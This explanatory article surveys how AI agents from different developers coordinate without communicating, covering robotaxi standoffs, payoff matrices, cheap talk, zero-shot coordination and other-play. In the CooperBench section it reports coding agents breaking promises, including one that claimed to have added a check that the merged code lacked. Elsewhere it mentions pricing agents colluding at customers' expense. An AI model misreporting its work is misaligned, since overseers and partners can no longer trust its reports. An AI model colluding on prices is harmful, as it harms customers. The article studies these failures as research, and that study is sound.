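# Encounters between AI agents built by different developers, without communication

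## What the no-communication case is

AI agents from different companies and governments now encounter one another while working for whoever deployed them. An *agent* here is a system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, and its *principal* is the person, company or state it acts for. In the no-communication case, the agents must choose what to do without exchanging messages, and their developers have not agreed beforehand on how the agents should act. The subject belongs partly to game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and partly to AI safety research, where some researchers regard the case as a realistic starting point.

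In a video that circulated in October 2026, a driverless Jaguar from Waymo met a box-shaped taxi from Amazon's Zoox head-on in Austin, Texas, on a narrow street with parked cars along both sides. A Tesla Cybercab also became stuck. According to a Chinese news report, 快科技's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab tried backing up to make room, but after several moves back and forth the street was still jammed. Each vehicle had only its own sensors and software, and could not communicate with another brand. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, mentions earlier standoffs between two robotaxis and suggests they happened because the makers had trained their vehicles to deal with erratic human drivers, whereas other robotaxis are erratic in a different way.

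### A passage wide enough for one

Without the Cybercab, the example has a Waymo and a Zoox facing a gap that only one can use at a time. Each can go or wait. Game theorists write such a situation as a *payoff matrix*, a table with one cell for each combination of choices. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the Waymo's principal and the second is the payoff to the Zoox's. The principals here are the companies, though passengers could also count as principals. The numbers are invented.

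| | Zoox goes | Zoox waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Waymo goes** | 0, 0 | 4, 3 |
| **Waymo waits** | 3, 4 | 1, 1 |

An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no agent would gain by changing only its own choice. "Waymo goes, Zoox waits" is an equilibrium because Waymo would drop from 4 to 1 by waiting, and Zoox from 3 to 0 by going. "Waymo waits, Zoox goes" is another, for the same reason. Both are also *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other outcome is better for one agent without being worse for the other.

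An equilibrium can still be a bad outcome. Suppose each vehicle in effect tosses a fair coin to decide whether to go or wait. Against a coin-tossing partner, going and waiting both pay 2 on average, so neither vehicle can gain by acting differently, and the pair of coin tosses is a third equilibrium. But the vehicles jam half the time, and either company would do better if its vehicle always went second, which pays 3.

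The matrix gives no help in choosing between the two good equilibria, because it looks the same from either end of the street. Any reason Waymo's engineers can find in it for going first is equally a reason for Zoox's. Engineers can of course add a rule of their own, and in their own tests the rule will work. Say one maker's vehicles go first when northbound, and the other's when southbound. Testing an agent with a copy of itself, or with the partner it trained with, is *self-play*. In self-play each maker's vehicles pass smoothly and average 3.5. Testing together agents that different teams trained or generated independently is *cross-play*. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, score it by trying both ways of assigning the roles:

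$$\text{cross-play score of } A \text{ and } B=\frac{S(A_1,B_2)+S(B_1,A_2)}{2}$$

Here $A_1$ is the policy, or full rule for acting, that agent *A* follows in role 1, and $S$ is the average score that a pair of policies earns. In the street example, the roles are northbound and southbound, and $S$ can be taken as the average of the two vehicles' payoffs. When the vehicle with the northbound-first rule is heading north, both vehicles go and each gets 0. When the vehicles swap directions, both wait and each gets 1. The cross-play score is therefore 0.5, compared with 3.5 in self-play. Neither developer could have discovered this by testing only its own agent.

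Agents from the same developer can also have trouble coordinating. Hayler and colleagues cite a 2024 video of two Waymo vehicles at a narrow passage, each trying to yield to the other. They based a small game on the scene, in which two agents must swap ends of a five-tile tunnel whose middle tile holds only one agent. Both agents move at the same time, and their shared score drops by one point each turn until they have swapped. The fastest swap takes six turns and requires one agent to stand aside while the other comes through. If both try to step onto the middle tile, neither moves.

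### Four things "no communication" can mean

An encounter is a no-communication case only if the developers have no prior agreement on how their agents should act in it, such as a rule about who backs up, and the agents have no channel during it, such as a radio link or a chat window. Either condition can hold without the other. Two fleets with no radio link could follow a rule that their developers agreed on years earlier, and two agents whose developers have never spoken may find themselves in the same chat.

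That definition allows very general agreements. Researchers call the problem of coordinating with an independently made partner at the first meeting *zero-shot coordination*. In the version Hayler and colleagues adopt, makers may agree in advance on a learning rule that refers to no particular game, but may not share policies. They could agree that their agents will avoid plans that depend on an arbitrary choice, but not that northbound goes first.

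In a related case, agents have a channel but can't trust the messages on it. How much this matters depends on what the agents want. Hammond, Chan and colleagues observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that if agents want exactly the same thing, one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow, since none has a reason to lie. On the Austin street, each vehicle would rather be the one that announces "I am going," and two vehicles can each send that message before receiving the other's. The agents also need to connect words to actions in the same way, which Hammond and colleagues call grounding the channel. They point out that agents with different interfaces to the same tools may fail to do this.

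The other closely related case is an encounter in which agents can make promises but nobody can enforce them. Enforcement hardly matters for the two taxis. Once both expect the Waymo to go and the Zoox to wait, neither gains by breaking its word, because the arrangement is an equilibrium. Enforcement matters when the outcome everyone would prefer is *not* an equilibrium and each agent is tempted to defect.

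The computer scientists Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985), in *Deals Among Rational Agents*, show how much changes once agents have both messages and enforcement. They had in mind, among other things, autonomous land vehicles from two NATO allies meeting with different goals. In their model each agent submits a list of joint moves that it would accept. Any move on every list is a possible deal, a fair arbiter picks one if there are several, and the agents must then carry it out. If both taxis list both ways of taking turns, the arbiter in effect tosses one coin for the two of them, and each averages 3.5 where two separate coins gave 2. (If each lists only the outcome in which it goes first, there is no deal.)

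Rosenschein and Genesereth also report that earlier work on agents without messages failed to prove that rational agents never make a joint move that is worse for all of them than some other. The proof failed because, when several joint moves are equally the best, agents that cannot communicate have no way to settle on one. *Deals Among Rational Agents* proves a close counterpart of this result for offers. A year later, *Cooperation Without Communication* (1986) kept to the harder setting, in which agents cannot communicate, and examined what they could gain if rationality applied to whole decision procedures as well as to single actions.

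### When an action becomes a channel

Agents without a communication channel can still watch each other. The Cybercab reversed in plain view, and a human driver would probably have read that as "after you." So the definition must distinguish behavior that others can see from a message.

One workable rule is to treat an action as a communication channel only if it meets two conditions. The agent must be able to vary the action to inform the other agent, with little effect on the action's other purposes. The two agents must also already interpret the action in the same way, or have had time to learn to. When both conditions hold, the encounter no longer counts as a no-communication case.

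Flashing a headlight is easy, but human drivers may not agree on what it means, since it can mean "go ahead" or "I am coming through." Language models can have the same problem. In one game that Hayler and colleagues used, the first player sees either a cat or a dog and can switch on a light at no cost. The second player sees only the light and guesses the animal, for a joint gain of 10 if right and a joint loss of 10 if wrong. In one episode, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, playing first, reasoned that a light that is on usually stands for the first option, the cat. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing second, decided that the "natural convention" was that it meant a dog, and the pair failed. The first player could also have paid 5 to remove the wall between them, which would have let its partner see the animal. Showing the animal needs no convention, and it would have left the pair with a sure gain of 5.

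A posted price is a doubtful case of communication. Rivals can read it, but its main purpose is to sell things, and a seller that raises it to send a message loses customers if nobody follows. Ordinarily, then, a price informs rivals only as a by-product. That changes if the seller uses a part of the price with no commercial effect, such as the final digit, to tell rivals something. The distinction matters in practice because scholars of competition separate *explicit* collusion, in which the parties communicate, from *tacit* collusion, in which they do not. Hammond and colleagues doubt that this division will hold up for AI agents, whose communication may look nothing like ours. They add that matching behavior does not prove that agents exchanged messages, since a common cause can also produce it. For example, two pricing agents with similar training might raise prices together without either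 having signaled anything.

The contents of a file on a shared server determine how to classify it. A half-finished output file is only a trace showing that another program is at work there. A lock file signals that other programs should keep off, but it works between agents from different developers only if both developers follow that custom, in which case the agents share a prior convention. A note in English addressed to whichever agent finds it is a message. Two language models already share most of what they need to read it, so once the second agent opens the file, the encounter has a channel, and the second agent still has to decide whether to believe the note.

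The line between communicating and not communicating is blurry, because agents that meet many times can turn the traces they leave into signals, as people do. The no-communication case is clearest in a brief first meeting.

### Identical, mixed and opposed interests

How much trouble strangers cause each other depends heavily on whether their interests are identical, partly conflicting or wholly opposed. Interests are identical only if the agents rank every outcome the same way. Two agents that both want a prize only one can win have symmetric but quite opposed interests. The taxis' interests partly conflict, since both want to avoid a jam but each would rather go first. If the 4, 3 and the 3, 4 were both 4, 4, the taxis' interests would be identical, but they would still face the problem of who goes first.

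Strangers cause the least trouble in two-player games with wholly opposed interests, which game theorists call zero-sum because one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Suppose a guard can watch one of two doors and an intruder tries one of them. The guard scores 1 if they pick the same door and loses 1 otherwise, and the intruder gets the reverse. A guard that chooses by flipping a fair coin averages 0 whatever the intruder does.

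At an equilibrium, the opponent can't raise its own payoff by changing strategy. Because its payoff is the negative of yours, it also can't lower yours. Your equilibrium strategy therefore guarantees you at least the equilibrium payoff against any opponent, including one from an unknown developer that plays badly or strangely. As Hammond and colleagues put it, designers in this setting can build a maximally capable agent without taking the other player into account. Two-player poker is one such game, and Manheim (2018) notes in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* that researchers had by then essentially solved the limited-bet version of Texas hold'em. However, an equilibrium strategy may fail to take full advantage of a weak opponent, and the argument breaks down with a third player, because one opponent's mistake can then lower your payoff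 and raise the other opponent's.

In the street example, the argument fails at its second step. When the Waymo goes and the Zoox waits, the Zoox can't raise its own payoff by changing its move, but it can lower the Waymo's by going too, which gives both 0. It has no motive to do this on purpose, but may do it anyway if Zoox's developers chose the other equilibrium, in which the Zoox goes and the Waymo waits. The equilibrium strategy "go" therefore gives the Waymo either 4 or 0, depending on which equilibrium Zoox's developers chose.

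Waymo can instead choose a strategy that protects it whatever the other vehicle does, but the most it can guarantee itself is an average of 2, by going at random one time in three. That is less than the 3 it would get by letting the other vehicle pass if it knew the other would take the gap. If the two sides' interests are made identical, with 4, 4 in both of the good cells, the best guarantee rises only to about 2.3, even though both vehicles could get 4. In both arrangements, a good result depends on what the other side expects, which a developer working alone cannot determine.

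Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by these arrangements of interests and by whether people want the agents to cooperate at all. *Miscoordination* is failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal. *Conflict* is failure to reach a mutually beneficial outcome among agents whose goals partly differ. It includes any outcome in such a setting that is not Pareto-optimal, so the term is broader than in ordinary usage and covers an exhausted fishery as well as a war. *Collusion* is cooperation where people wanted competition, as when sellers keep prices high at their customers' expense. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems become more capable, but warn that conflict and collusion may get worse. Real encounters do not always fit neatly into one category. By the strict definitions, the jam in the matrix is a conflict, because each vehicle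 would rather go first. Yet Hammond and colleagues treat two autonomous vehicles on the same road as having nearly identical goals, because a collision would harm both far more than getting slightly ahead would benefit either.

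## Why it is taken as a realistic starting point

### From helpful agents to strangers

Most early research on groups of AI agents relied on assumptions that ruled out a standoff like the one in Austin. In the early 1980s nearly everyone in the field, then known as distributed artificial intelligence, assumed that the agents had the same goal or at least compatible goals. The agents would share data and take on any task that another agent requested. That left mostly questions of efficiency, such as how to divide up work or stop two agents from using the same resource at once. Rosenschein and Genesereth called the premise of common or compatible goals the *benevolent agent assumption* and did not rely on it in their own work.

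They gave several examples of agents that might not be benevolent. An automated secretary must represent its owner's wishes when arranging a meeting with another secretary, automated or human. Autonomous land vehicles may have different goals even if they come from two battalions of the same army, and vehicles from opposing armies may both gain by delaying a fight. Robots building a space station share a goal, but their immediate tasks can conflict if one runs low on fuel or a part drifts away. On a Hebrew University web page about this period, Rosenschein describes the work as the first in AI to use game theory to analyze encounters between agents.

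These examples are good evidence that agents' interests will differ, but weaker evidence that agents will be unable to talk, since two secretaries, for instance, can phone each other. Rosenschein and Genesereth used the examples to introduce a model in which agents exchange offers. A companion line of work studied interaction without communication. It began with a 1984 Stanford report by Michael Genesereth, Matthew Ginsberg and Rosenschein, and continued in a 1986 paper with the same title, *Cooperation Without Communication*. The 1986 paper's abstract starts from the premise that intelligent agents "must be able to interact even without the benefit of communication."

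*Using focal point learning to improve human–machine tacit coordination* (Zuckerman, Kraus and Rosenschein, 2010) gives four reasons why agents might have to coordinate without communicating: communication may use too many resources, it may reveal the agents to someone they are hiding from, the equipment may be damaged, or the two sides may have no common language. The paper is about machines working with people, but it also covers a situation where no single designer controls both partners, so nobody can build an arbitrary rule into both.

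*Designing Conventions for Automated Negotiation* (Rosenschein and Zlotkin, 1994) explicitly describes machines from different manufacturers. IBM might have built one person's personal digital assistant, while another company built the next person's. Rosenschein and Zlotkin wanted such machines to reach agreements over shared resources such as switching nodes and storage, so they assumed some kind of communication channel. The no-communication case is realistic only if agents from different developers also meet without such a channel.

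### Why agents from different makers meet unprepared

A developer could prepare its agent for other companies' agents by training it against copies of them, or alongside them in a simulator that all the developers share. It could also use copies of its own agent, which is called self-play, or invented partners with varied behavior. Copies of the real agents would probably be the best preparation, but companies guard their most capable systems closely and have reason to be suspicious when a rival asks to borrow one, even if the stated purpose is safety. A shared simulator requires cooperation from the same rivals. Developers can use self-play and invented partners without anyone's permission, so these methods are the likely default, even though the two taxi makers did not foresee their clash through self-play.

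Secrecy is less of a barrier for language models than for taxis. Anyone can pay for access to most commercial models, so researchers such as Hayler and colleagues can pair models from different companies. But this access comes only after release, and the next version may act differently. Customers may also have given a rival's model their own instructions and tools, and the resulting agent can behave quite unlike the one the developer tested.

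Agents might instead learn about each other once they are in use. Trading programs already train on market data that include other programs' trades, and a robotaxi company can record every encounter with another company's cars. This is probably the best reason to doubt that agents from different developers will stay unfamiliar with each other's behavior. After a few hundred encounters on narrow streets, Waymo's engineers would have a fair idea of how a Zoox behaves at a gap. But recordings go out of date when the other company updates its software, and two companies that learn at the same time can overcorrect. If each fleet learns that the other tends to go, both may switch to waiting.

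Learning from experience also helps little in encounters that are rare and important. Two military systems that meet in a crisis may have no earlier meetings to learn from, and their developers may not want them to be predictable. The developers could agree to train the systems together in simulated crises, but that would require trust that rivals in a crisis tend to lack.

The channel between agents can fail for physical reasons. A vehicle may have no radio that another brand's vehicle can receive, a third party may jam the signal, or the agents may have to act before a message could arrive and get an answer. People who design teams of agents plan for this even though they control both ends of the channel. *Robustness to Lost Messages* describes an approach in which agents keep acting while they wait for a teammate's reply, because an agent that stopped to wait could wait forever. Messages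 can improve an agent's picture of the world, but each agent must be able to maintain that picture on its own. Agents from different makers need this ability at least as much, since neither maker can test the other's end of the channel.

Agents may also fail to communicate because they do not know that other agents are present. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in multiagent systems* describes an experiment based on behavior the company had seen in real use. The experimenters had three copies of one Claude model rewrite the same Python program, which sat on a separate machine, each in a different programming language. They did not tell any copy about the others, then watched for four hours to see how the copies would respond to one another. All three could write English, but they could not address messages to agents they did not know existed. These agents came from one company, but agents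 from two vendors working for different departments of the same customer could encounter each other in the same way, and they would have less in common.

### The objection that language models can talk to anyone

Language models have made much of this picture out of date. Before them, two programs could exchange messages only if somebody had designed a format that both could use. *Agent Communication Languages*, a 1998 article on the formal languages agents then used, describes an unresolved tension between standardizing such a language and letting its users develop dialects, both of which were desirable. Language models largely avoid the problem because they can read ordinary prose and usually work out an unfamiliar format from a few examples.

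Protocols for finding and addressing other agents are spreading too. Google released Agent2Agent in 2025 so that agents from different companies could describe their abilities to each other and hand over tasks. The automated secretaries of 1985 would now email each other, so their developers would learn little from a theory that rules out communication. Hammond and colleagues accept much of this. They expect an inability to communicate to cause fewer failures as agents improve, with most of the remaining failures occurring where agents must act in a split second or where communicating takes a lot of resources.

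The objection seems right for most office software. It is weaker on the road, because cars of different brands have no communication link, and better English would not give them one. This may be temporary, since robotaxi companies could install a common radio system, and they probably will if standoffs become expensive enough.

Some encounters would still happen without communication even if the technology were better. A submarine that transmits may give away its position. An army that jams its enemy's radios also blocks any message the enemy's vehicles might have sent to its own, including an offer to back off. Competition law is meant to stop sellers from discussing their prices with each other, and those that do risk prosecution, so a lawful pricing agent has to set its price without asking what its rivals plan to do. The assumption of no communication is realistic in all these settings,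 and also in the opening minutes of any encounter that nobody planned.

### What messages can add in theory

Agents that can talk may still fail to agree. Rosenschein and Genesereth point out that when several plans are equally good, agents can choose between them with very little communication. They only need to identify themselves, provided they also share a rule, such as that the agent with the lowest name takes the lowest-ordered action. License plates already identify taxis, but the Waymo and the Zoox don't share a rule that the lower plate goes first. With a radio, one of them could propose it, but both plates would already be in view, so the taxi with the higher plate could tell that the rule puts it second and might reject it.

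Game theorists call messages *cheap talk* when they cost nothing to send and do not bind the sender. The payoffs from the Austin example show how far cheap talk can go. Suppose that the two taxis each send one message at the same moment, either "going" or "waiting." If the messages differ, each taxi does what it announced, which is an equilibrium. If the messages match, each taxi falls back on its own coin toss, which pays 2 on average. Let $p$ be the probability that the other taxi announces "going." In a balanced arrangement, each taxi does equally well with either message:

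$$2p+4(1-p)=3p+2(1-p)$$

The left side is the average payoff from announcing "going," and the right side is the payoff from announcing "waiting." They are equal when $p$ is two thirds, and each company then averages about 2.67. If matching messages lead to another round of messages before the coin tosses, the results improve further:

| Rounds of messages | Average payoff to each company | Meetings that end in a jam |
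|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.67 | 28% |
| 2 | 2.93 | 19% |
| 3 | 2.996 | 17% |

More rounds bring the average closer to 3 but never above it, and the taxis still jam about one time in six, because each taxi is less likely to yield when it has more chances left. With three rounds to go, it opens with "going" 94% of the time. An arbiter tossing one coin for both of them would give each company 3.5.

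Even these modest gains depend on both makers having programmed the same response to each pair of messages. Suppose Zoox's engineers decided that a vehicle should go after announcing "going" twice, because the repetition signals commitment. Waymo's engineers may have chosen the same rule, or they may have programmed their vehicle to toss a coin, and neither company can use the radio link to find out in advance.

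Cheap talk helps even less when each agent is tempted to defect. Suppose two agents from different companies share a server, and each can limit its own jobs or run them at full speed. Each agent's favorite outcome is to run at full speed while the other holds back, followed by both holding back, then both running at full speed, and last, holding back alone. Game theorists call a situation with this ranking a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each agent does better by running at full speed whatever the other does, so both do it, although both would prefer that both held back. Each also wants the other to hold back whatever it plans to do itself, so it would send the message "I will hold back" whether or not it was true, and the other agent learns nothing from it.

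Binding promises, such as the matched lists of offers in *Deals Among Rational Agents*, change this. Rosenschein and Genesereth prove that an agent can always safely list its favorite outcome, since at worst nobody else lists it. They also prove that an agent can leave out any other outcome that pays no more than it could get by its own move without a deal. For this they assume that the other side has fixed its offers in advance. (The result can fail against a perverse partner that grants your best deal only if you have also listed a poor one.)

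On the shared server, neither agent will list the outcome in which it alone holds back. Each knows this about the other, so each knows that its own favorite outcome, in which only the other agent holds back, will not be on the other's list. An agent therefore loses nothing by adding "we both hold back" to its list, and doing so may produce a deal. Both agents add it, and because it is the only outcome on both lists, they must carry it out. The 1984 work, which had no messages, could reach the same result only by adding assumptions about how the other agent reasons.

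The taxis are harder to help because they disagree about which deal is best. If the Waymo expects the Zoox to list both orders of passing, it does better to list only the order in which it goes first. If the Zoox reasons the same way, the lists have nothing in common. Rosenschein and Genesereth noticed this problem in a similar game and suggested a "conjunctive offer". A taxi could offer both orders as a package. The other taxi would have to match the package exactly, so neither could keep only the order it prefers, and an arbiter would then choose one of the two at random.

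But the Zoox must also choose to offer that package. To get a single solution, Rosenschein and Genesereth assume that the agents are *similar bargainers*: each will accept any deal that the other would accept in its place. They admit that some agents may be tougher negotiators than others, and warn that the assumption compares the agents' payoffs directly, which standard utility theory does not ordinarily allow. So even a model with messages, enforcement and a fair arbiter needs an assumption about how alike the two agents are, and that assumption is hardest to justify for agents from different developers.

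### What messages added in an experiment

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how a communication channel affects language-model agents that write software. Each of its 652 tasks starts from a real open-source code library and gives each of two agents one feature to add. The features are compatible, since for every group of features the researchers wrote a version of the code that contains all of them and passes all the tests. The agents still have to coordinate because the features involve the same parts of the code. In 77% of the tasks, even the researchers' own solutions for the two features conflict with each other.

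Each agent sees only the description of its own feature and works on a private copy of the code. It can message its partner in plain English at any time, and the message appears in the partner's next prompt. When both agents have finished, a program tries to merge their changes. If ordinary merging fails, a small language model tries to repair trivial clashes, such as differences in indentation, so that these do not count as failures to coordinate. The researchers then run the tests for both features, and the pair succeeds only if the merged code passes them all.

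Communication should easily help here, because a failed merge ruins both features, so neither agent has much reason to lie and no promise needs enforcing. Yet pairs running on OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded only about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent writing both features. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. In a smaller test of 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

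Khatua and colleagues also ran the tasks with messaging switched off, and success rates did not differ significantly for any of the five models they tested. With messaging on, the agents spent as much as a fifth of their steps on messages. For four of the models, messages significantly reduced merge conflicts, which arise when two agents make incompatible changes to the same lines. Conflicts occurred in 29% of the runs that had a plan in the first turn, compared with 52% of the others. Successful runs also contained more references to particular lines and files.

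Khatua and colleagues' explanation is that the agents agreed on where to edit but not on what to build. In one case, two agents divided up the line numbers correctly but never discussed what values their code should use. Their code merged without conflict, but the program failed its tests.

The researchers read 50 failed runs to find out what else had gone wrong and assigned each a main cause. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly explained its work and the other carried on as if that work did not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. One agent said it would add a check at certain lines and later reported that it had finished, but the merged code contained no such check. Its partner could not see this because each agent could look only at its own copy. The remaining 26% were failures of communication. For example, one agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred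 and got no answer.

Khatua and colleagues suspect that training partly causes the difficulty. Developers teach models to be wary of claims they cannot check, because users sometimes try to mislead them, but a partner working on a separate copy has to take much on trust. They did not test this idea. If it is right, the difficulty should be worse between agents from rival companies, because wariness is more often justified there.

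Some pairs coordinated well, but this was rare. In those runs, both agents explicitly confirmed who would do what, or they assigned each other exact ranges of lines. Sometimes one agent proposed two complete plans, each specifying both agents' tasks, and the other picked one. Messages like these leave the partner little to guess, and an agent that stays within its own lines cannot overwrite its partner's work even if it misunderstands what that work is for.

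The experiment is limited as evidence about encounters between strangers. Khatua and colleagues report results one model at a time, so the partners were copies of the same model and probably shared many habits. Their benchmark also allows pairs of different models, which may do worse. Besides working alone, the single agent had the advantage of reading both descriptions, so part of the gap reflects information that the paired agents could have sent each other but often did not. The models date from 2025, and current ones would probably score higher, at least on the coding.

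Other experiments support the same conclusion. Khatua and colleagues cite *The Collaboration Gap*, a 2025 paper by Davidson and colleagues, for the finding that models that can do a task alone do worse at it when they have to collaborate. In the game from Hayler and colleagues, which involved models from different companies, GPT-5.2 misread the light signal, but the light could only be on or off. The two models would almost certainly have succeeded if they could have exchanged a single word.

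For agents that can talk, the no-communication case is mainly a baseline. Khatua and colleagues could tell that messages were not raising the success rate only because they had also run the tasks without messages. If they had only tested agents with messages, they would have seen a lot of sensible-looking conversation and a success rate of 25%, but they could not have told whether the conversation affected that rate.

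The silent outcome also affects what agents will agree to when their interests differ, since an agent has no reason to accept a deal that gives it less than it could get without one. In the street example, the Waymo can guarantee itself only 2 without a deal, so it should be willing to go second for 3. If it knows a detour worth 3.2, it should refuse a deal that always makes it go second, but it should still accept a coin toss over who goes first, which gives it 3.5 on average.

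## Shared goals and incompatible conventions

The taxis in Austin could still jam even if neither company cared whose vehicle went first, because one maker might use the northbound-first rule and the other the southbound-first rule. Each rule is a *convention*, like driving on the right. It is one of several equally workable ways to act, and it works only if the others follow it too. Two agents can each follow their own convention perfectly and still fail because the conventions differ.

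### Opposite rules for an ambulance

Hammond and colleagues tested two driving models that had learned opposite conventions. They fine-tuned one version of GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, on the US rule that drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. GPT-4, a larger model, generated the training examples, and people reviewed them. In each simulated run, a version of GPT-4 that can interpret images described a street scene, and the two fine-tuned models chose what to do. They failed in 31 of 40 runs, typically by leaving the ambulance no clear path. Models without this fine-tuning failed in 2 of 40.

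This is good evidence that learned conventions can clash, but little evidence of how often they will. The models are old, the training data were synthetic, and the experimenters picked two rules they knew would conflict. The untuned models probably agreed so often because they started with the same habits. A real car in Delhi or Dallas would also have to obey local traffic law, a convention that a government has already set for every maker. But the law may not settle who backs up on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides.

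Driverless cars have had standoffs both within one company's fleet and between companies. The Austin jam involved vehicles from three makers, while the 2024 video shows two Waymos. Hayler and colleagues point out that a car that tends to yield does well among human drivers, who take the opening. Two such cars, however, wait for each other. The two Waymos had the same software, which gave both the same reason to wait when one of them had to do something different. A single maker can fix this alone, for example by having the car with the lower fleet number go first, but two makers would have to agree on the rule.

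### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced zero-shot coordination as the question of which learning rule designers should all use if their agents must work together in situations nobody has foreseen. One of their examples is cars from different firms that meet in new traffic situations every day.

In the formal version, all the players share one reward. Each designer uses the learning rule to train a complete team, keeps one agent and discards the rest. The kept agents then play together once. Their policies are fixed by then, so a good score has to come from the learning rule, not from anything the agents find out about each other.

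*Ad hoc teamwork* is an older problem in which an agent can usually learn about its partners during play. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) called for agents that could cooperate with many types of unfamiliar teammates when nobody could work out a team strategy in advance. A robot joining an existing soccer team is a standard example. In one common method, the agent starts with a list of possible partner types and updates its estimate of which type it has met as it watches its partner.

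Suppose a taxi initially assigns equal probability to the other vehicle being a "pusher" or a "yielder." Pushers creep forward in the first second 80% of the time, and yielders do so 20% of the time. If the other vehicle creeps forward, the probability that it is a pusher rises from 50% to 80%, and the taxi should probably wait. This method works if the list of types includes one similar to the other vehicle, and if that vehicle does not change its behavior as quickly as the taxi updates its estimate.

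A zero-shot agent has no such evidence, but it can assume that its partner's designer also planned for encounters with strangers. An ad hoc agent can't always assume this, because its teammates' designers may never have considered such encounters.

Not everyone treats these as separate problems. In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) define ad hoc teamwork as designing agents that can collaborate with new teammates without prior coordination. This definition is broad enough to cover both. *Making Friends in the Dark* (2023) describes zero-shot coordination as a special case with a single teammate that the agent knows has computed an optimal solution to the task. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) applies ad hoc teamwork to language models but lets them talk freely, so its experiments fall outside the no-communication case.

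### Ten levers

A small game shows the difference between the two problems. In this game, described by Hu and colleagues, two strangers each choose one of ten levers independently. If both pick the same lever, it pays out, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. The levers have no numbers or positions that both players can see, so the nine that pay 1 look alike.

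In self-play, a pair of agents soon settles on one of the nine levers that pay the maximum for a match. Which one they settle on depends on chance events early in training. When one of these agents meets an agent from a pair trained elsewhere in the same way, the chance that both chose the same lever is one in nine. They therefore earn about 0.11 on average, even though each developer's own tests would have shown a perfect score of 1.

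The 0.9 lever is the right choice for strangers because it is the only one that both can single out. If both pull it, they get 0.9 every time. A pair trained together by self-play would never choose it, since they can always do better with one of the others. If all ten levers gave a reward of 1, two strangers could only guess and would get 0.1 on average, so lowering one lever's reward to 0.9 raises what they can get from 0.1 to 0.9. Two strangers who both pull the odd lever do better than two who guess among the other nine as long as its reward is more than one ninth.

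All this assumes the partner reasons the same way. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) notes that an ad hoc agent trained to work well with a population of self-play agents would choose at random among the levers with a reward of 1. Those partners never pull the 0.9 lever, so pulling it would earn nothing.

A developer therefore has to judge what other developers have done. Let $f$ be the fraction of partners that pull the 0.9 lever, and suppose the rest are spread evenly over the other nine. The 0.9 lever is the better choice if

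$$0.9f>\frac{1-f}{9}$$

which holds when $f$ is more than about 11%. So the safe lever does not need to be the usual choice before it becomes the sensible one, but somebody has to start.

### How other-play finds the odd lever

*Other-play* is the learning rule that Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020. It changes self-play so that an agent gains nothing from an arbitrary choice. The designer first lists the symmetries of the game, which are the ways of relabeling it that leave every payoff unchanged. In the lever game, these are all the ways of shuffling the nine levers that pay 1. During training, the program draws a random shuffle for each episode, so that the two agents act on differently labeled versions of the same game. The agent learns the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

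$$J_{OP}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

Here $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' parts of the policy, $\phi$ is a random relabeling, and $J$ is the average score of the pair. If both players follow the policy "pull lever 3," the relabeling usually makes the partner pull a different lever, and the pair matches one time in nine. No shuffle moves the 0.9 lever, so players who both pull it always match, and training converges on that policy.

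Hu and colleagues also tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game that researchers often use to study coordination. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and must play cards of each color in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. They have a limited supply of hints, each of which identifies all the partner's cards of one color or number. Skilled teams use conventions to give hints extra meaning, so a hint that a card is green might also mean "play it now."

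The researchers trained 12 agents with each method, varying the random starting point and the design of the neural network. Agents trained with standard self-play averaged 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 with one another (the cross-play score). In one mismatched pair, an agent gave a color hint to mean "discard your first card," and its partner took it to mean "play your second card." Adding other-play raised the cross-play score to 15.32. Training agents to also predict whether each of their cards was playable raised it to 17.65 without other-play and 22.07 with it. Hu and colleagues think the prediction task worked by encouraging agents to act on solid information about the cards.

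Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. When different people played the same deck with the two agents, the other-play agent did better on 15 decks, tied on 2 and did worse on 3. The trial was small, but playing with people is a harder test than playing with other copies of the same program.

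Other-play gives up some payoff when the partner turns out to be familiar, as the 0.9 lever shows. Someone must also supply the list of symmetries, which is easy for levers or card colors and much harder for a city street. And other-play blocks only the conventions that depend on a symmetry. In Hanabi the colors are interchangeable, so an other-play agent cannot give green a private meaning. But one agent used a hint of *any* color to mean "play your fifth card," a rule that stays the same however the colors are reshuffled.

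Treutlein and colleagues found a further gap. In each round of their two-round game, each player pulls one of two identical levers, and the pair gains 1 for a match and loses 1 for a mismatch. The players can only guess in the first round, and then each sees what the other did. If they matched, they can guarantee a second match by both repeating their choice or by both switching. If they didn't, they guess again.

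Other-play rates the two plans as equally good, since each earns 0.5 on average, and separate training runs may learn different ones. If one agent repeats after a first-round match and the other switches, they always miss in the second round, so together they average −0.5.

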